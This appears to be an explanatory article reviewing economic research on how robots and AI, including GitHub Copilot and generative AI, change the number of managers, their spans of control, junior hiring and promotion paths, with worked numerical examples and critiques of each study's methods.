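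Responsibility is the hardest part of a manager's job to hand over to AI. Software can recommend a dismissal, but the employee, and perhaps a court, will want a person to answer for it. Many firms have not settled who that person is. *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) reports that a survey of 775 business leaders by the Conference Board, a research organisation, found that ownership of AI-related decisions was inconsistent or unclear.

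### Robots and AI before ChatGPT

Some early evidence of how automation affects managers comes from robots. Canada imports nearly all its robots, so customs records show which firms bought them. In *The Robot Revolution*, Dixon, Hong and Wu (2021) found that Canadian firms investing in robots employed more people in total but fewer managers, and that each remaining manager supervised more staff.

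In Dixon's earlier version of the study, doubling a firm's stock of robots was associated with roughly 1 per cent more employees and 5 per cent fewer managers. The suggested reason is that robots repeat a task precisely without getting tired, so managers have less work to check. Managers also lost authority to workers, who made more of the decisions about training, and to owners and head offices, who more often chose the production technology.

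The evidence on total employment is stronger than the evidence on managers. It covers 168,729 firms between 2000 and 2015. Dixon also used robot prices and how well each industry's work suited robots to test whether firms were buying robots simply because they were growing. The evidence on managers comes from a survey of 3,981 workplaces between 2001 and 2006 and lacks that test. At workplaces that adopted robots, the number of managers halved in three years. The fall is so large that something else may have happened at the same time, such as a reorganisation or a change in job titles.

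Firms that invested in AI in the 2010s also became less top-heavy. AI then mostly meant software that made predictions or recognised patterns in images and text. In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) used online CVs to measure how many AI specialists a firm employed and how senior its staff were. Van Reenen (2022), who discussed the paper at a conference, puts the sample at 1,218 listed firms. Between 2010 and 2018, a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's share of AI specialists was associated with a rise of about 1.6 percentage points in the share of junior staff, and with falls of 0.8 points in the share of middle managers and 0.7 points in the share of senior managers.

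Firms that invested in AI also grew, so their number of managers could rise even as managers' share of staff fell. If a firm with 1,000 staff and 200 middle managers grows to 1,100 staff while the managers' share drops from 20 to 19.2 per cent, it ends up with 211 middle managers. The results held when Babina and her co-authors used only the differences in AI hiring that came from the supply of specialists. But their measure misses firms that bought AI from a supplier instead of hiring people to build it.

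Ordinary office software may have had a similar effect. *Beyond automation* (Neely, 2026) summarises research from the business school INSEAD on about 3,000 large American companies from 2010 to 2019. After companies adopted collaboration tools such as Jira, Asana and Slack, they had fewer managers per employee. The researchers distinguish tools that help one manager supervise more people from tools that let colleagues coordinate directly. Both make a firm flatter, but only direct coordination gives staff more say. Firms can set up AI agents to concentrate authority, for example by reporting every delay to the boss, or to spread it by helping teams settle clashes themselves.

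### Do firms that adopt AI want more managers?

Job adverts from much the same period suggest the opposite. Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues found in *AI adoption and the demand for managerial expertise* that firms asking for more AI skills also advertised more management jobs. They analysed 375 million American adverts from 2010 to 2022, according to IESE, the business school where several of them work. Each one-percentage-point rise in AI adoption was associated with 2.5 to 7.5 per cent more management vacancies. Startups Magazine reports that vacancies for jobs involving neither AI nor management fell by 13 per cent.

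In their adverts, employers also asked managers less often for budgeting, planning and staff management, and more often for creativity, sales and dealing with stakeholders. This fits *Skill Deprioritization* fairly well, though the two studies differ on the number of vacancies. Both suggest that employers need managers to do less routine administration.

The working paper's summary concludes that adopting AI "drives" demand for managers, but the journal version, *Artificial intelligence adoption and the demand for managerial expertise*, claims only an association. The caution is justified because *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that exposure to generative AI was more likely to lead to adoption in firms whose hiring in 2022 showed more managerial capacity. Adopters could therefore have more demand for managers than other firms even if AI had no effect on that demand.

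Managers can also slow adoption. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* reports an experiment in which 2,000 American and British managers each watched one of three videos, about AI's productivity benefits, its potential to displace workers, or an unrelated topic. The displacement video made those who watched it less willing to adopt AI or argue for it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The researchers measured intentions, not what managers later did at work. But if managers act on such intentions, AI will arrive later in firms where they feel threatened and have influence, much as the 1997 survey of city governments suggested for computers.

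### An AI assistant for software developers

AI can reduce the need for coordination without replacing managers if it gives staff less reason to consult one another. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) studied this among software developers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as they type. In 2022 GitHub, which hosts software projects, offered Copilot free to developers who maintained its most popular open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and change. It chose the projects using a secret ranking with a cut-off. Developers just above and just below the cut-off should have been similar, so the researchers attributed later differences to Copilot.

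Coding's share of activity was 5.4 percentage points higher among developers who qualified. Project management, which includes dealing with reported faults, assigning them to people and reviewing other developers' code, had a share 10 points lower, from a base of about 40 per cent. Those who qualified also worked on projects with far fewer other people. Hoffmann and his co-authors conclude that AI could flatten hierarchies, because developers who can solve a problem with Copilot don't need to ask a person.

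Copilot probably can't explain all the difference. In the first year, qualifying for free access raised the share of developers who ever used it by only about 6 percentage points. Even if all those extra users had given up project management, the group's average share of project management would have fallen by about 2.5 points (6 per cent of 40), not 10. More developers used Copilot in the second year, but the gap in use between the two groups would have had to quadruple to explain the result. The cut-off may have separated developers who differed in other ways, or people on the same project may have benefited from each other's use of Copilot.

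The direction of the result is still plausible. The result is harder to apply to a company, because open-source maintainers usually coordinate volunteers rather than hire, assess and dismiss employees. Two of the five researchers also worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

### Fewer juniors for each senior colleague

Since 2023, firms that adopted generative AI have cut back on junior staff more than senior staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used CVs and job adverts from about 281,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, and 10,433 firms had done so by March 2025. Junior employment at those firms fell by about 9 per cent relative to other firms in the six quarters after the start of 2023, while senior employment continued on its earlier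 trend. The junior decline came mainly from slower hiring, as in the Stanford payroll study.

Measuring adoption firm by firm is better than sorting occupations by exposure, but an advert for a specialist is a rough sign of adoption. A firm whose staff all use chatbots without a specialist counts as a non-adopter. The timing is also hard to explain, because junior jobs began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have given AI much of the work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut hiring in anticipation. The adopters were also much larger than average and may have reacted differently to the end of the pandemic boom. The researchers found no sign that higher interest rates hit adopters' junior staff harder, but they can't rule out every such difference.

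Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, used the timing of contract reviews to better separate AI's effect from differences between firms. They followed 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub to manage their code. These firms reviewed their GitHub contracts on schedules set before the business version of Copilot came out in January 2023. A review brought legal, purchasing and security staff together, which made it easier to add Copilot. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

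Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a contract review, technical hiring fell by an estimated 29 per cent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. The firms did not lose or dismiss more people, and their total technical staff did not shrink in the first year. Contract reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot existed, or on the hiring of accountants afterwards, so budget cycles probably do not explain the fall.

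This is the strongest evidence so far that generative AI changes whom a firm hires. It covers only technical staff and one product, up to mid-2025, and AI agents have become much more capable since. The 29 per cent estimate depends on the assumption that reviews affect hiring only through Copilot. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

### Fewer questions or more to check

Garicano's model helps explain why AI could either widen or narrow a manager's span of control. The earlier formula, 1/(fh), assumed each worker handles one problem an hour. If a worker handles n problems an hour, the span is 1/(nfh). AI that answers workers' questions widens the span by lowering f, the share of problems they pass to their manager. AI that helps each worker produce more raises n, which narrows the span because the manager has more work to check. The figures below are invented and assume the firm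 handles 300 problems an hour in every case.

| Situation | Problems per worker per hour (n) | Share passed up (f) | Manager's hours on each (h) | Span | Workers | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| AI answers questions | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 | 300 | 15 |
| AI also triples each worker's output | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 100 | 15 |
| Much of the extra output needs checking | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 100 | 45 |
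| AI helps with the checking too | 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 100 | 9 |

When AI answers questions and triples each worker's output, each manager supervises fewer workers than before, but the firm needs only half as many managers because it has far fewer workers. A narrower span therefore doesn't guarantee that managers' jobs are safe. If the firm sold three times as much, it would keep all 300 workers and need 45 managers, 50% more than it started with.

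AI may also take over either level of the hierarchy. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models AI agents that have a fixed amount of knowledge and can either do the work themselves or advise people who do it. A "bottom-automated" firm uses AI as its workers and keeps a human manager to solve the problems they can't. A "top-automated" firm uses AI to solve problems for human workers, so managers lose that part of their job.

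Some workplaces already resemble the bottom-automated firm. Andy Williamson, the training executive quoted by Goldman, describes the new skill as giving several agents the right work and "checking what they send back". EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) mentions an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles. The AI investor Kai-Fu Lee argues in an opinion article, *AI agents need middle managers too* (2026), that jobs built around moving and reconciling information must change once that work becomes cheap.

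*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) predicts that spans of control will narrow first and widen later. In its model, early AI either replaces some front-line staff without much changing experts' workload, or lets firms hire less skilled staff, who need more help. Later, AI becomes good enough that fewer problems reach an expert, and spans widen. A firm that removes managers too early would be short of people to handle exceptions and check quality when it most needs them.

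So far, the data on generative AI fit the narrowing stage somewhat better. If a firm had five juniors for each senior colleague, the 9 per cent fall that Hosseini and Lichtinger found would reduce that to about 4.5. Raymond and Dillon found the same shift in hiring, though it was too small to change total staff within a year. But many senior staff manage nobody, so these ratios are only indirect evidence about managers' spans of control.

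*Skill Deprioritization* provides the main evidence on the other side. It found that exposed companies advertised fewer management jobs relative to other jobs, which would widen spans if it lasted and if companies filled the non-management jobs. Robots and earlier AI were also associated with wider spans or fewer managers, but they didn't produce large amounts of text and code for someone to check. None of these studies counted each manager's reports in the same firms before and after the firms adopted generative AI, which would be a direct test.

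### Managers who remain after a cut

When a firm removes a level of management, someone else has to supervise the people who reported to it. In a survey of technology managers published by O'Reilly, 29 per cent said they had more direct reports and 22 per cent said they had more teams. Managers should know how many people report to them, so these answers are fairly reliable, but they don't show whether AI, cost cutting or growth caused the increases.

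How much harder the job becomes depends on how much other work AI removes. Suppose each direct report takes two hours of a manager's week. A manager who goes from 6 direct reports to 13 has 14 more hours of work. If coordination meetings fill a third of a 40-hour week, as Williamson estimates they can, AI would have to take over all of them to keep the manager's hours about the same. An April 2026 Fortune article on "megamanagers" says AI may free managers to coach and plan, or they may have too many direct reports to do either.

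Most of the published evidence that managers are exhausted is opinion. Fortune cites a Gartner survey in which 75 per cent of human resources leaders believed that managers were already overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities. That figure doesn't measure managers' hours, health or resignations. The same article cites Gallup's finding that only 21 per cent of employees worldwide are engaged in their work, with some of the sharpest drops in satisfaction among managers. This is better evidence because Gallup asked people about their own experience, but its figures don't separate firms that cut layers of management from firms that didn't.

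Researchers could test the claim by comparing sick leave, resignations and working hours at firms that removed a layer of management with those at similar firms that kept it. Doubling the number of people a manager supervises probably does some harm, but the harm could be small where staff are experienced and the work is routine, and large where the manager has many beginners to train.

There is even less evidence on whether staff lose direction. Tilo repeats a warning from Korn Ferry that companies cutting middle managers risk losing a "vital link" with employees. Korn Ferry sells advice on leadership and organisation, so it has an interest in the subject, but the warning could still be right. The Canadian robot study found that workers took over some decisions about training as the number of managers fell. Staff may therefore need less direction if a firm gives them authority along with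 the extra work. Hoffmann and his co-authors found that developers worked with fewer people, which could mean that they needed less guidance or that they received less.

Some business leaders expect more cuts. In the Conference Board survey, 38 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer middle managers and 36 per cent expected fewer front-line managers and project leaders, but only 4 per cent expected cuts among top executives. Some respondents were probably more willing to predict cuts to other people's jobs than to their own.

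### Fewer steps to promotion

Removing managers also leaves staff fewer posts to move up to. In the earlier example, a firm with 1,000 workers had 100 front-line managers with a span of 10, but only 50 with a span of 20. If a tenth of the managers leave each year, five posts open up instead of 10. Each promotion is also a bigger step, because a new manager supervises 20 people from the first day instead of 10.

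Measured promotions have not fallen at firms that adopted generative AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the promotion rate for juniors rose slightly. The rate could rise without any new senior posts, because fewer juniors were competing for the existing ones. Raymond and Dillon found that firms filled as many experienced software engineering jobs internally as before, but external hiring for those jobs fell by about 13 per cent. New hires into those jobs had about 1.3 more years of potential experience. For now, juniors who already have a job seem better placed than people trying to get one.

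Hiring fewer beginners could also leave firms short of managers later. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) argues that AI is reducing entry-level opportunities in software engineering, and *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) warns that juniors may lose access to the best firms and mentors.

KPMG analysed British and American job adverts and found that those asking for AI skills rose by 57 per cent between January 2024 and January 2026, while those for entry-level jobs fell by 12 per cent. In Britain, firms took 51 days to fill management posts that required such skills and 30 days to fill entry-level ones. The gap could be an early sign that managers with AI skills are becoming scarcer, but management posts may always take longer to fill.

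Lynn Wu, who co-wrote the Canadian robot study, told Knowledge at Wharton that firms need to rethink the traditional career ladder. They could, for example, teach juniors to direct and check AI's work from the start, as KPMG suggests. It will take years to find out whether that trains good managers. Someone who missed a first job in 2023 might not have become a middle manager until the 2030s, so a shortage of middle managers would not yet appear in employment data.
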